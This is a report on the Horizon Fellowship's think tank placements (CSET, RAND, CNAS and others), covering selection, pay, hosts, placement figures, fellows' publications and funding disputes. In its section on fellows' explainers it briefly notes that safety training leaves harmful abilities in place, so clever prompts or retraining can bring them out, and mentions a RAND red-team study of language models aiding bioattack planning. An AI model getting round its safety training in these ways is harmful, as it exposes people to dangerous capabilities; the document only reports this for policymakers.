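# Horizon Fellowship placements at think tanks: CSET, RAND, CNAS and other hosts

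## How the fellowship works and what is different about the think tank track

The Horizon Fellowship is a US programme for people who know about artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and other emerging technologies and want to work on policy. It gives them a short training course and then pays them to work full-time in Washington, DC, for up to two years. The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), a Washington nonprofit, runs the programme. Fellows go to one of three kinds of host: an executive branch agency, a congressional office or committee, or a think tank. Horizon calls these routes tracks.

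A think tank is an organisation that studies public policy and tries to influence it from outside government. The Brookings Institution and RAND are independent nonprofits, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University. None of them can pass a law or issue a regulation, so their influence depends on someone in government reading and using their work. Besides publishing reports, they do work that the public doesn't see. Todd Moss, who runs a nonprofit on energy poverty and once served in the State Department, explains in Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government* that most of his policy work is one- and two-page memos, each written for a particular official and never published. He thinks plenty of good analysis goes unused because nobody puts it into a form that an overloaded official can absorb.

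### Why technical experts rarely get in unaided

Few machine-learning engineers or virologists move into policy work, though they seem well suited to that kind of translation. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that recommends Horizon to donors, reports that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government. It attributes this to slow hiring, procedures that outsiders find hard to navigate, and pay far below industry levels.

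Those are mostly faults of government, but think tanks have their own difficulty hiring technical people. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist by training, was on the team that launched CSET in 2019 and helped to hire its staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled candidates who knew the technology very well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was "really risky", he said, and it was often easier to teach a policy person the basics of AI. He knew of very few programmes to which he could send the people he turned away. A fellowship reduces the think tank's risk because someone else trains the newcomer and pays for the first months, and the think tank sees the person's work before deciding whether to offer them a job.

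Neil Chilson, a former software engineer who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thinks the old barriers also affected which engineers came. In an interview for Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* (2026), he argued that engineers who were optimistic or neutral about technology stayed in industry, where the money was, while the pessimists went into policy. If he is right, an easier way in should change the mix of people as well as their number. Chilson said that Horizon helps with the problem, but he was speaking to Zwetsloot for Horizon's own newsletter.

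### Origin

Zwetsloot took the idea to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that already provided most of CSET's money. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity for one, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project on a trial basis. The first call for applicants, for Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, closed in September 2021 for placements starting in 2022. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the grantmaker, said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico article, that Horizon's people "originally started the fellowship as consultants to Open Phil" until they could set up their own organisation and pay fellows directly. Levine said that even in that period Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

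Horizon became a separate nonprofit in 2022. Zwetsloot, a co-founder, was its executive director when The Chronicle of Philanthropy interviewed him in November 2023.

### From application to first day

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's current call for applications, which is for placements beginning in 2027. Applicants had until August 30, 2026 to choose a track and answer the written questions. Interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test follow. Horizon looks for knowledge of a technology, which may come from a job, a degree, research or serious self-study, and does not require policy experience. It planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

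Training runs from January to March 2027 and is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep a job or finish a degree. The summary on the Rutgers jobs site gives its length as ten weeks. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in the field. The 2027 call gives no weekly hours, but Open Philanthropy's second *Technology Policy Fellowship* call, for the 2023 cohort, estimated seven to ten hours a week outside the weekend sessions. All tracks now take the same course, although in the fellowship's first years congressional fellows trained separately, full-time and in Washington.

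Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows decide which host organisations to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on application materials and helps with interview practice, and each host decides whom it wants. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that someone had compared the service to a dating app. The comparison is fair in that both sides must agree to a placement and Horizon does not assign anyone. Selection for the fellowship therefore does not guarantee a placement. Under the 2023 rules, think tank finalists had two months after training to find a host, and those who failed left the programme. However, Horizon reports that most fellows get several offers and that nearly all find a place.

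The placement usually starts in the summer, and Horizon begins paying the fellow's salary only then. From that day the host organisation supervises and directs all of the fellow's work. Horizon used the same wording on this point in the terms for the 2026 cohort (Opportunity Desk, 2025). A think tank therefore gets a full-time member of staff whose tasks it sets but whose salary it does not pay. Zwetsloot described this slightly more loosely to the Chronicle, saying that the fellow and the host choose the topic together. He also said that Horizon takes no policy positions and passes none on to fellows.

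Funding worked differently in the first round, when Open Philanthropy paid some fellows through scholarship grants and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host needed.

### How the three tracks differ

The levels and lengths in the table come from Horizon's 2027 call. The descriptions of work and the citizenship rules are the ones Open Philanthropy published for the first two cohorts.

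| | Think tank | Congress | Executive branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Junior fellow, fellow, senior fellow | Fellow, senior fellow | Fellow, senior fellow |
| First term | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for the others | 12 months | 12 months |
| Typical work | Research, articles and reports, events, briefings for policymakers | Drafting legislation, preparing hearings, briefing members | Research and analysis, policy documents, coordination between agencies |
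| Security clearance | Seldom necessary | Seldom necessary | Often necessary, above all in national security departments |
| Non-citizens | Permanent residents; some F-1 students | Permanent residents, in most offices | Permanent residents, in certain offices |

A second term is possible on every track. For the 2023 cohort, the funder, the fellow and the host all had to agree to it, and the total was limited to 24 months for fellows and 12 for junior fellows. Junior fellows therefore could not reach the advertised "up to two years" under those rules, and the 2027 call keeps their first term at six months. The Rutgers summary, which lists one to two years of funding, also overstates what a junior fellow can count on at the outset. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that a fellow could change hosts for the second term, spending the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency,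 or the other way round. The think tank track can therefore be a first step into government for people who cannot or do not want to start there.

Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. In the listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the junior level is a branch of the think tank track. The 2027 call treats level and track as separate choices but keeps the restriction. Neither gives a reason, but the job descriptions from the first two rounds suggest one. Fellows on both government tracks were expected to have several years of professional experience, and executive branch fellows also had to show strong expertise and an ability to handle the politics within and between offices. At think tanks, a recent graduate could help with research on existing projects, write short pieces, organise events and support communications. More experienced think tank fellows could lead research projects, brief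 policymakers and publish their own reports.

Congress employs plenty of recent graduates, but often as staff assistants, whose duties include answering constituents' requests for help and for flags. A congressional fellow supplies technical knowledge that the office lacks, which is hard to do straight out of university. Experience seems to matter more than degrees for this role. Open Philanthropy's list of the first class includes Julia Pan, who went to a Senate subcommittee with a bachelor's degree after working at a startup accelerator and the Federal Trade Commission. All four junior fellows in that class went to think tanks, though two of them already had master's degrees.

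Citizenship is the other large difference. Horizon's predecessor programme could not sponsor visas on any track, so every fellow needed an existing right to work in the United States. That is usually enough for a think tank, because it is a private employer. Federal offices add further restrictions, and many national security posts require a clearance, for which a non-citizen may be ineligible. The 2023 call therefore opened only the think tank track to some international students. They had to hold an F-1 visa, the ordinary US student visa, and be in their first year of Optional Practical Training, a scheme that lets foreign students work in their field after graduating. According to the call, its citizenship rules were due to the constraints of host organisations. The Rutgers summary for 2027 says only that fellows must be eligible to work in the country. Some think tank posts are still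 closed to non-citizens, because research for the Defense Department or an intelligence agency can also require a clearance.

Paying the fellow is also simpler at a think tank. According to the Politico article, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to cover salaries in Congress and federal agencies. A think tank needs no such permission to accept a researcher whose salary comes from elsewhere.

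### Levels and pay

The fellowship had two levels, junior fellow and fellow, until the 2027 round added a third, senior fellow. Junior fellows now typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD. Fellows have at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD. Senior fellows have 12 or more years of work experience, including extensive leadership experience, and Horizon expects them to lead areas of work and advise senior decision-makers. No senior fellows have started yet, and it is unclear how think tanks, which have senior researchers of their own, will use them.

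Pay has risen with each of the rounds below. The figures are annual rates.

| Cohort | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow | Health or benefits payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | none | $15,000 |
| 2026 | $75,000 | $113,000 | none | $15,000 |
| 2027 | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more | $17,000 |

Fellows in the 2027 cohort also receive $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 towards moving to Washington. The salary rates are annual, so a junior fellow who serves a single six-month term earns about $39,000. Between the 2026 and 2027 cohorts, the fellow rate rose by 15% and the junior rate by 4%, so a fellow now earns two-thirds more than a junior fellow, compared with half more in 2023.

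Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon wanted the 2023 rates to be high enough that salary would not be the reason to turn the fellowship down, but not so high that they attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The second aim is harder to reconcile with the new rates than the first. It also matters for think tanks, because a host that wants to keep a fellow after the term ends has to pay the salary itself.

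### Horizon's other programmes

The fellowship is Horizon's main programme, and two others are easy to confuse with it. The Career Accelerator is a nine-month, part-time, remote course of mentoring and job-search help, advertised in La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Participants can request up to $100,000 for things like an unpaid policy role or a move to Washington. Horizon directs anyone who mainly wants a full-time placement of one or two years to the fellowship instead. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security. Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) reports that it takes only US citizens and pays from $170,000, or $250,000 at senior level. Horizon also runs career workshops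 and the AI Policy Leadership Network.

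## Which think tanks have hosted fellows, and where fellows go next

Ten think tanks appear as hosts in Horizon's calls for applicants, in outside accounts or in fellows' biographies. Each call gives only a few examples. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, from the summer of 2025, lists CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). The call that Binghamton University reproduced a year later lists FAI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, but not CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) reports that RAND and the Heritage Foundation have also recruited fellows, but doesn't name the fellows.

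Biographies are better evidence because they connect a particular person to a host. Brookings' *Joseph B. Keller* lists Keller, a cognitive scientist, as a Horizon technology fellow. The Federation of American Scientists has hosted at least two fellows and profiles them in *Eric Gomez* and *Jack Titus*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Daniel Irowa-Omoregie* profiles a Horizon fellow there. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity graduate about to start at the Council on Strategic Risks.

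| Host | Field and political position | Who names it as a host |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Security and technology; nonpartisan | *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (2025) |
| RAND | Research for government and others; nonpartisan | The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023), Washington Examiner (2025) |
| Brookings Institution | Most areas of public policy; often seen as centre-left | The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023), Founders Pledge (undated), Brookings (undated) |
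| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | International affairs; nonpartisan | Founders Pledge (undated), Binghamton University (2026) |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | Defence and foreign policy; bipartisan | Founders Pledge (undated) |
| Heritage Foundation | Most areas of public policy; conservative | Washington Examiner (2025) |
| FAI | Technology policy; right of centre | *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (2025), Binghamton University (2026) |
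| Council on Strategic Risks | Biological, nuclear and climate-related threats; nonpartisan | Georgetown University (2025, as a plan) |
| FAS | Science policy and nuclear weapons; nonpartisan | Federation of American Scientists (undated) |
| NTI | Nuclear and biological threats; nonpartisan | NTI (undated) |

Some of these political labels come from the organisations themselves. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a House hearing document about RAND's president, calls RAND "nonpartisan", and CSIS's job advertisement *Senior AI Technology Fellow* (2025) calls CSIS "bipartisan". An organisation that doesn't side with a party can still employ people with strong views on, for example, chip exports to China. Heritage and FAI are openly on the right. None of the ten is as far to the left as Heritage is to the right, but a list compiled from examples can't show that Horizon prefers one side.

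The 2026 cohort was due to start work in the summer of 2026, and its hosts are harder to identify. The best lead is NTI, where Irowa-Omoregie, who has a medical degree, works on ways to make insurers and other investors bear some of the cost of biological risks. Irowa-Omoregie's profile gives no start date, so the placement could instead belong to the 2025 cohort. NTI's connection with the programme predates Horizon, since NTI also took Shayna Korol as a biosecurity fellow through Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship.

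### CNAS: a partner with no known fellow

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank on defence and national security, works with Horizon, but none of the sources in the table lists it as a host, and no named Horizon fellow has been found there. The sources are far from complete, so CNAS may still have hosted fellows.

CNAS's known connection to Horizon is the AI Policy Leadership Network, which CNAS (2025) announced that November as a joint project with Horizon and FAI. The part-time programme introduces experienced people from government, the military, think tanks and industry to others in AI policy, but it doesn't place them at CNAS.

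CNAS also selects fellows of its own. CNAS's *NextGen Class of 2026* describes the Shawn Brimley Next Generation National Security Leaders Fellowship, a year-long, part-time leadership course for about 25 people aged 27 to 35 who work or study elsewhere. The 2025 class, which CNAS (2025) lists by name, included a Princeton doctoral student who was a technology and national security policy fellow at RAND. RAND chooses those fellows itself, though the role is easy to mistake for a Horizon placement. Similarly, a "junior fellow" at the Carnegie Endowment may well have come through the *James C. Gaither Junior Fellows Program*, which Carnegie runs for students interested in international affairs, rather than through Horizon.

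### From a think tank into government

Brian O'Neil was to start at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, in June 2025 and then move to a placement in the executive branch. He had worked at several biotech startups before taking a Georgetown master's degree in biohazardous threat agents and emerging infectious diseases, intending to move into policy. Bill Daddio, an adjunct professor there, recommended the Horizon Fellowship to him.

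Georgetown University gives no reason for that order, but two seem plausible. O'Neil knew the biology and had spent a career in companies, so a few months at a small security think tank would be a chance to learn how officials discuss biological threats and to meet some of them. A think tank can also take on a new researcher quickly, while a federal department may first have to finish its paperwork and perhaps a security clearance. O'Neil called the fellowship "the first step" towards a long-term goal of public service.

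The profile dates from before O'Neil's first day, so it describes the plan but doesn't show that O'Neil reached the executive branch. It also illustrates how hard it is to count fellows by track. Georgetown introduces O'Neil as someone who "will be working in the executive branch". A tally that gave each fellow one track would probably list O'Neil there too and omit the months at the think tank.

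Other fellows came to think tanks from different backgrounds. Titus had taught philosophy at a high school in Austin, finished a master's degree in economics in May 2023 and was publishing for FAS by July. Gomez had already spent more than nine years at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, working on nuclear weapons and missile defence, and went to FAS partly to learn more about AI. Zwetsloot had originally worried about technical people who knew nothing of policy, and Gomez is closer to the reverse. Keller had both technical and policy experience. She joined Brookings in August 2022, according to the CV that Brookings (2022) published, after working as a science policy fellow at the National Science Foundation and running federal relations for the American Psychological Association.

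The later careers of these three are harder to trace. Keller became a nonresident fellow at Brookings, an affiliation people usually hold alongside a main job elsewhere. FAS describes Gomez and Titus as former fellows and lists no later employer for either.

The destinations that Horizon advertises are nearly all in government, including the State Department, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the Senate Commerce Committee, the Government Accountability Office and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. But Horizon lists them for alumni of all tracks together, and a government job is a much smaller step for a fellow who started in a Senate office than for one who started at Brookings. The Washington Examiner reports that many fellows receive full-time offers from the office where they served or from another part of government. Its two examples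 are fellows who served at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, so neither shows where think tank fellows go next.

### How many fellows there are

Horizon had 27 fellows in its 2025 cohort and 35 in 2026, its largest so far. The 2026 figure comes from Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from that January. According to the advertisement, Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, and a shortage of its own staff was the main obstacle to further growth. If so, hosts would take more fellows than Horizon can currently train.

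The same advertisement says the fellowship has helped more than 100 experts fill policy roles, which is consistent with the figure of 80 only if it includes the 35 people who were just starting their training. Horizon's figure of "over 150" counts people helped by all its programmes, not just fellows.

These totals combine the three tracks. The Washington Examiner counts 15 placements in Congress, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats. If that count is complete, at least 65 of the roughly 80 fellows placed by January 2026 went to federal agencies or think tanks. The article doesn't give separate figures for agencies and think tanks.

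### The placement rate

Horizon's figures for success have changed over time, and so has their wording.

| Source | Fellows who found a host | Fellows who stayed in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge (undated) | 100% | 100% in policy and public service |
| *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (summer 2025) | 100% | 100% including graduate study; more than 90% in full-time policy and government roles |
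| Horizon Institute for Public Service (January 2026) | 100% | "a large majority" |
| Binghamton University (July 2026) | "nearly 100%" | Over 90% in full-time policy and government roles |

The placement rate was still 100% in January 2026 but "nearly 100%" by July. Horizon had scheduled matching for the 2026 cohort in April and May, so the most likely explanation is that one or two of those 35 fellows found no host. A single unplaced fellow would lower the cohort's rate to 97%. The July call doesn't explain the change. It also uses the term "matching rate" where the previous year's call used "placement rate", and the two could differ if a fellow and a host agreed on a post that then fell through.

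A difference of a few points hardly matters, and for think tanks even a placement rate near 100% probably doesn't mean much. Because Horizon pays the salary, the host has to provide little beyond a desk and some supervision. The rate also depends on whether Horizon counts finalists who had to leave because they found no host. If it left them out, the rate would be 100% no matter how many there were. A more demanding test would be how often a think tank offers the fellow a job on its own budget once Horizon stops paying, but none of the calls or advertisements includes that figure.

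### The retention rate

Most of the apparent drop in retention, from 100% to just over 90%, comes from a change of definition. The 2025 call gives both figures. The 100% covers alumni who went on to full-time policy and public service jobs "or to graduate programs", while the lower figure covers only full-time roles in policy and government. A fellow who left to study at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, one of Horizon's own examples, would count only towards the first figure. By 2026 Horizon was advertising only the stricter figure, which is the more useful of the two.

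The stricter figure, 90%, counts alumni who moved into "policy and government" after the fellowship. That category includes permanent jobs at think tanks as well as federal agencies, and may include jobs on the policy teams of AI companies. The figure also doesn't show how long alumni stayed, so it could include someone who joined a Senate committee and left for industry six months later.

### What Founders Pledge could and couldn't learn

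The main outside assessment comes from Founders Pledge, which interviewed several current and former fellows and several people who work in US policy. All thought Horizon's team was good at securing strong placements. The fellows also said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. Founders Pledge doesn't give the number of interviews or explain how it chose the interviewees.

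The Founders Pledge evaluation is undated, but it was probably written before the 2025 cohort started work. Founders Pledge credits Horizon with more than 50 placements, and subtracting the 27 fellows of 2025 from the total of more than 80 leaves a little over 50. At most three cohorts could have finished by then, and Founders Pledge thought it "too early" to judge the fellowship's effect on careers with confidence.

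More time alone wouldn't settle the matter, because the evaluation has no comparison group. Horizon selects people who are likely to stay, as Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy when explaining its pay rates, so one would expect high retention even if the training and placement added nothing. The fellows' statements are some evidence that the programme did add something, but people are likely to think well of an organisation that has just given them a salary and a start in a new career.

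The fellowship's effect probably varies a lot among fellows. Gomez, who had nine years at Cato, could very likely have found another think tank job without it. Titus, who came from a classroom, might not have entered policy otherwise. A retention rate counts the two equally if both stay in policy.

A fairer test would follow applicants whom Horizon narrowly rejected and see how many reached policy jobs anyway. For the think tank track, it would also need to separate fellows by their first host. Founders Pledge reports a single rate for all fellows, so its figures don't show which think tank fellows later moved into government.

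## What fellows have published at their host think tanks

Fellows' published work shows more about what they do at a think tank than retention figures do. The easiest to trace is that of two junior fellows at CSET, Thomas Woodside and Matthew Burtell. Both had computer science degrees from Yale and worked on CSET's Foundational Research Grants team. Woodside had done machine-learning research at UC Berkeley and at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, according to CSET's *Thomas Woodside*. Burtell was a network administrator on a Navy aircraft carrier before university and graduated in 2023, according to CSET's *Matthew Burtell*.

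CSET's pages on the two fellows list nine works between them: five explainers, two comment articles and two reports.

### Burtell and Toner on testing the AI that government buys

In March 2024 Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, which Burtell wrote with Helen Toner, who directed CSET's strategy and its research grants. The article begins with MiDAS, an automated system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Some went bankrupt or lost their homes. The Biden administration hoped to prevent such failures by setting conditions on the AI that federal agencies buy. Its executive order of October 2023 called for AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and draft guidance for agencies followed two days later. Burtell and Toner supported the aim but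 thought nobody had good enough tests to enforce it.

They explain the problem by comparing AI with drinking water. Everyone wants clean water, but a regulator has to know which contaminants could make it unsafe, how to test for each one and how much of each is acceptable. Researchers took decades to find out. The Environmental Protection Agency now keeps a long list of contaminants, with a detection method and a permitted concentration for each.

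AI had nothing comparable, and some of its problems were better understood than others. Engineers knew that a self-driving car trained in fair weather might fail in the rain, but they had no dependable way to prevent it. They had many tests and partial remedies for bias but did not agree on which tests were valid. They had almost no way to measure how well a chatbot persuades its users.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, had already published a framework that divides trustworthiness into 11 qualities, and a "playbook" with links to dozens of methods. Burtell and Toner compare the playbook to a water-safety website that links to different brands of test kits. An official deciding whether to buy a particular system would still have to choose a test and decide what result was good enough.

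Burtell and Toner mainly recommended more funding. NIST's new AI Safety Institute had received no new money. Senators had proposed $10 million, while Britain had promised its own institute £100 million (about $125 million) a year. Burtell and Toner wanted Congress to commit close to the British sum and to give the National Science Foundation more for basic research. A system that processes applications for housing assistance needs different standards from one that recognises wildlife in photographs, so they didn't ask for one universal test, but they also didn't want each agency or official to invent its own.

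The argument is stronger than its opening example. Michigan could have found what was wrong with MiDAS by having people check a sample of the accusations, which requires no new science. The case is a good reason to make agencies test what they buy, but Burtell and Toner's main point is that agencies wouldn't know how to test many systems. The persuasive chatbot is a less vivid example but illustrates that point better.

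The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 House draft, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. That is ten times the amount Burtell and Toner called "a meager beginning". CAISI would get the money only if Congress also provided it in a spending bill.

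### Explaining language models to policymakers

The explainers cover how language models work and mostly don't recommend laws. Three of them form a March 2024 series, *Large Language Models Explained*. CSET lists Parts 2 and 3 on Woodside's page. Part 1 is very probably Burtell's, because Burtell's page lists one explainer from the series and the acknowledgements in Part 1 include Woodside but not Burtell. The acknowledgements in Parts 2 and 3 include Burtell but not Woodside.

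CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* (Part 1) describes training as a cycle of predicting, checking and updating. The model receives "Mary had a little", predicts the next word and compares its prediction with the real text. A mathematical procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that "lamb" becomes more likely next time.

In Part 2, *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* (CSET), Woodside shows that a model trained only in this way is awkward to use. When someone asked an early model for the capital of France, it might add "(2 points)", as if the question came from an exam. Developers therefore train the model further, often by having people compare pairs of answers and rewarding the model for producing the kind they prefer. Woodside mainly warns policymakers that this training makes a model unlikely to use a harmful ability but doesn't remove it, so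 a user with a clever prompt, or someone who retrains the model, may be able to bring it out.

Part 3, CSET's *Multimodality, Tool Use, and Autonomous Agents*, is the most dated of the three. It covers agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In early 2024 Woodside thought most of them were too unreliable for real uses, such as finding and buying the cheapest flight between two cities.

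One reason was that errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. A small gain in reliability at each step therefore makes much longer tasks possible. Agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Woodside advised readers to take seriously the possibility that this would happen soon, though he didn't predict it.

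The policy questions at the end of Part 3 have lasted better. One is who should pay if an agent causes harm: the company that built the model, the one that built the software around it, or the user. Others are whether an agent should have to disclose what it is and whether it should be allowed to control financial or biological systems.

### Woodside on sudden jumps in ability

Woodside's most useful explainer for Congress was probably CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, because it challenged something a congressional committee had written. The dispute began in 2022, when researchers, mostly at Google, argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities are absent from smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Three-digit addition became a standard example.

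A Stanford group replied in 2023 that the jumps were a "mirage" produced by the scoring. If a model gets credit only for a completely correct answer, its score can jump while its accuracy on each digit rises steadily. For example, a model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³, which is 12.5% when *p* is 0.5 and 73% when *p* is 0.9. When the researchers gave partial credit instead, they found smooth improvement and could predict the jump from it.

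The House Science Committee concluded that the Google-led paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Woodside thinks that goes too far. The paper had already warned that all-or-nothing scores might hide gradual progress. Those scores are also often the ones that matter in practice, because a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that can't do it at all.

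Woodside's best objection is that the Stanford group devised its smooth measures after others had found the jumps, whereas a government needs the forecast beforehand. For complicated dangers, it is hard to know what to measure. Woodside's example is a RAND experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. The models of the time didn't seem to help. It would be difficult to design a partial-credit score that showed in advance how large a model would have to be to help.

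This doesn't prove that dangerous abilities will arrive without warning, and Woodside doesn't claim it does. He criticises the popular press for exaggerating, for example in a *60 Minutes* voiceover about AI systems "teaching themselves" skills. One of the hypothetical dangers in the explainer was a model that could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities, which models can now do.

### Woodside on reporting rules

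Woodside took a clearer political position in *Keeping Up with the Frontier*, a comment article from February 2024. The 2023 executive order required companies developing the most advanced AI to report the results of their safety tests to the federal government, and Woodside urged Congress to write a stronger, more permanent version into law. Woodside accepts that experts disagree about when AI will pose severe risks, but argues that many see a real chance it will be soon, and that the government can't respond to a risk it hasn't detected.

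The worry about permanence was justified, as President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By mid-2026 Congress had still passed no comprehensive law on AI development, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

That draft act would require more of companies than the order did. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, explains that it would apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have revenues above $500 million. They would have to publish safety reports before deploying new models, report accidents to CAISI and accept outside audits. A narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Neither bill is evidence that Woodside's article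 had any effect, since many other people were asking for similar rules.

### How far the views differ

Neither fellow argues against regulating AI or dismisses catastrophic risk in these pieces. Burtell and Toner write mainly about systems that agencies were already buying, while Woodside writes more about what future models might do.

After CSET, Burtell worked on the political right, first as an AI fellow in the office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, and then as a senior policy analyst at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump. AFPI's profile of Burtell opens with Thomas Jefferson's praise of a frugal government that leaves people free to pursue their own industry, and TechCongress' profile mentions an interest in making it easier for entrepreneurs to build things. The Lawfare article gives little sign of this political leaning,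 as it recommends more public money and common federal standards.

Burtell also went on to work in Congress after a think tank fellowship. That move seems to have come through TechCongress, a separate fellowship that places technologists in congressional offices, so Horizon deserves only part of the credit.

Woodside and Burtell, who come from the same team, are a very small sample of Horizon's fellows. Their work contains nothing specifically on export controls and only briefly covers biosecurity, in which other fellows specialise. Fellows at Heritage, FAI or RAND may well have published arguments that neither Woodside nor Burtell would make.

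The emphasis may differ at a right-of-centre host such as the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). In a newsletter about the FRONTIER Act, FAI urges Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's technical capacity, much as Burtell and Toner did for its predecessor. But FAI sees no need to put CAISI in charge of regulation, and would leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. The newsletter's author isn't known to be a Horizon fellow, so the newsletter is evidence only about the host.

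### Work that the public doesn't see

Burtell's job at CSET also included evaluating proposals for technical AI research grants. That may have mattered more than the articles, because some research happens only if it gets a grant. But outsiders can't tell which proposals Burtell favoured or whether CSET followed the advice. Private briefings and memos are just as hard to trace. A fellow who spent a year writing memos for one Senate committee could have had more influence than Woodside without publishing anything.

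Fellows have a personal reason to publish, even if no official reads their work. In a guide for Washington interns, the Horizon Institute for Public Service says that a policy brief or blog post is often "the price of admission" to a think tank job.

### What a byline can show

A byline is good evidence of where someone worked and under what title, but it doesn't show who had the idea or who wrote which paragraph. Lawfare's *Matthew Burtell* identifies Burtell as a Horizon junior fellow at CSET, and FAS's *Thomas Woodside* does the same for Woodside. Toner was much more senior than Burtell, who had graduated only the year before, but either could have done most of the work on their Lawfare article. CSET publicised the article in *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, which presented both as CSET experts and didn't mention Horizon.

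Colleagues also influence what a fellow publishes. Part 1 of the language model series lists ten people thanked for comments, and Parts 2 and 3 list eight each. One of the ten is Jack Titus, presumably the former teacher who was a fellow at FAS, so fellows at different hosts may read each other's drafts.

A report can also come out after its author's fellowship has ended. Burtell co-wrote a report on AI in military decision-making, which CSET published in 2025. It recommends that commanders who use AI set clear limits on its role, train operators and watch for biased data. Burtell was already a junior fellow in March 2024, and the 2023 cohort's rules limited junior fellows to 12 months, so the fellowship had probably ended by the time the report came out. If so, either the report took a long time to publish or CSET kept Burtell on after Horizon stopped paying.

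Biographies and staff pages also tend to omit the Horizon label. The AFPI and TechCongress biographies both mention Burtell's time at CSET but not the fellowship. CSET's *Our Team* page described nobody as a Horizon fellow in July 2026. CSET may have had none then, which would fit its absence from the examples in that summer's call, or it may have listed a fellow under an ordinary job title. Searching by byline will therefore mostly find fellows who published at hosts that used the label.

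Influence is even harder to establish. A citation in a committee report would show that a staff member had found the work, but they might have wanted support for a decision already made. An invitation to testify has the same weakness. Better evidence would be a change to a bill's text after a fellow's briefing, along with an explanation from someone in the congressional office.

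## The dispute over funders' influence on think tanks

Critics of the fellowship have focused more on who pays the fellows than on what they write. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy was also giving tens of millions of dollars directly to think tanks, some of which hosted those fellows. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

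Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to a 2009 pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities. Many of its members now think advanced AI could destroy humanity. The critics Politico interviewed feared that grants and salaries were spreading this view to Congress and the think tanks that advise it.

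### The grants to think tanks

The amounts and purposes below are the ones Politico reported.

| Think tank | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Purpose | Horizon fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 | Not stated | Yes |
| RAND | $5.5 million in April 2023, $10 million in May 2023 | Risks from advanced AI; biosecurity | Yes |
| CNAS | Several, including one in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre | Dangers of advanced AI | None known |

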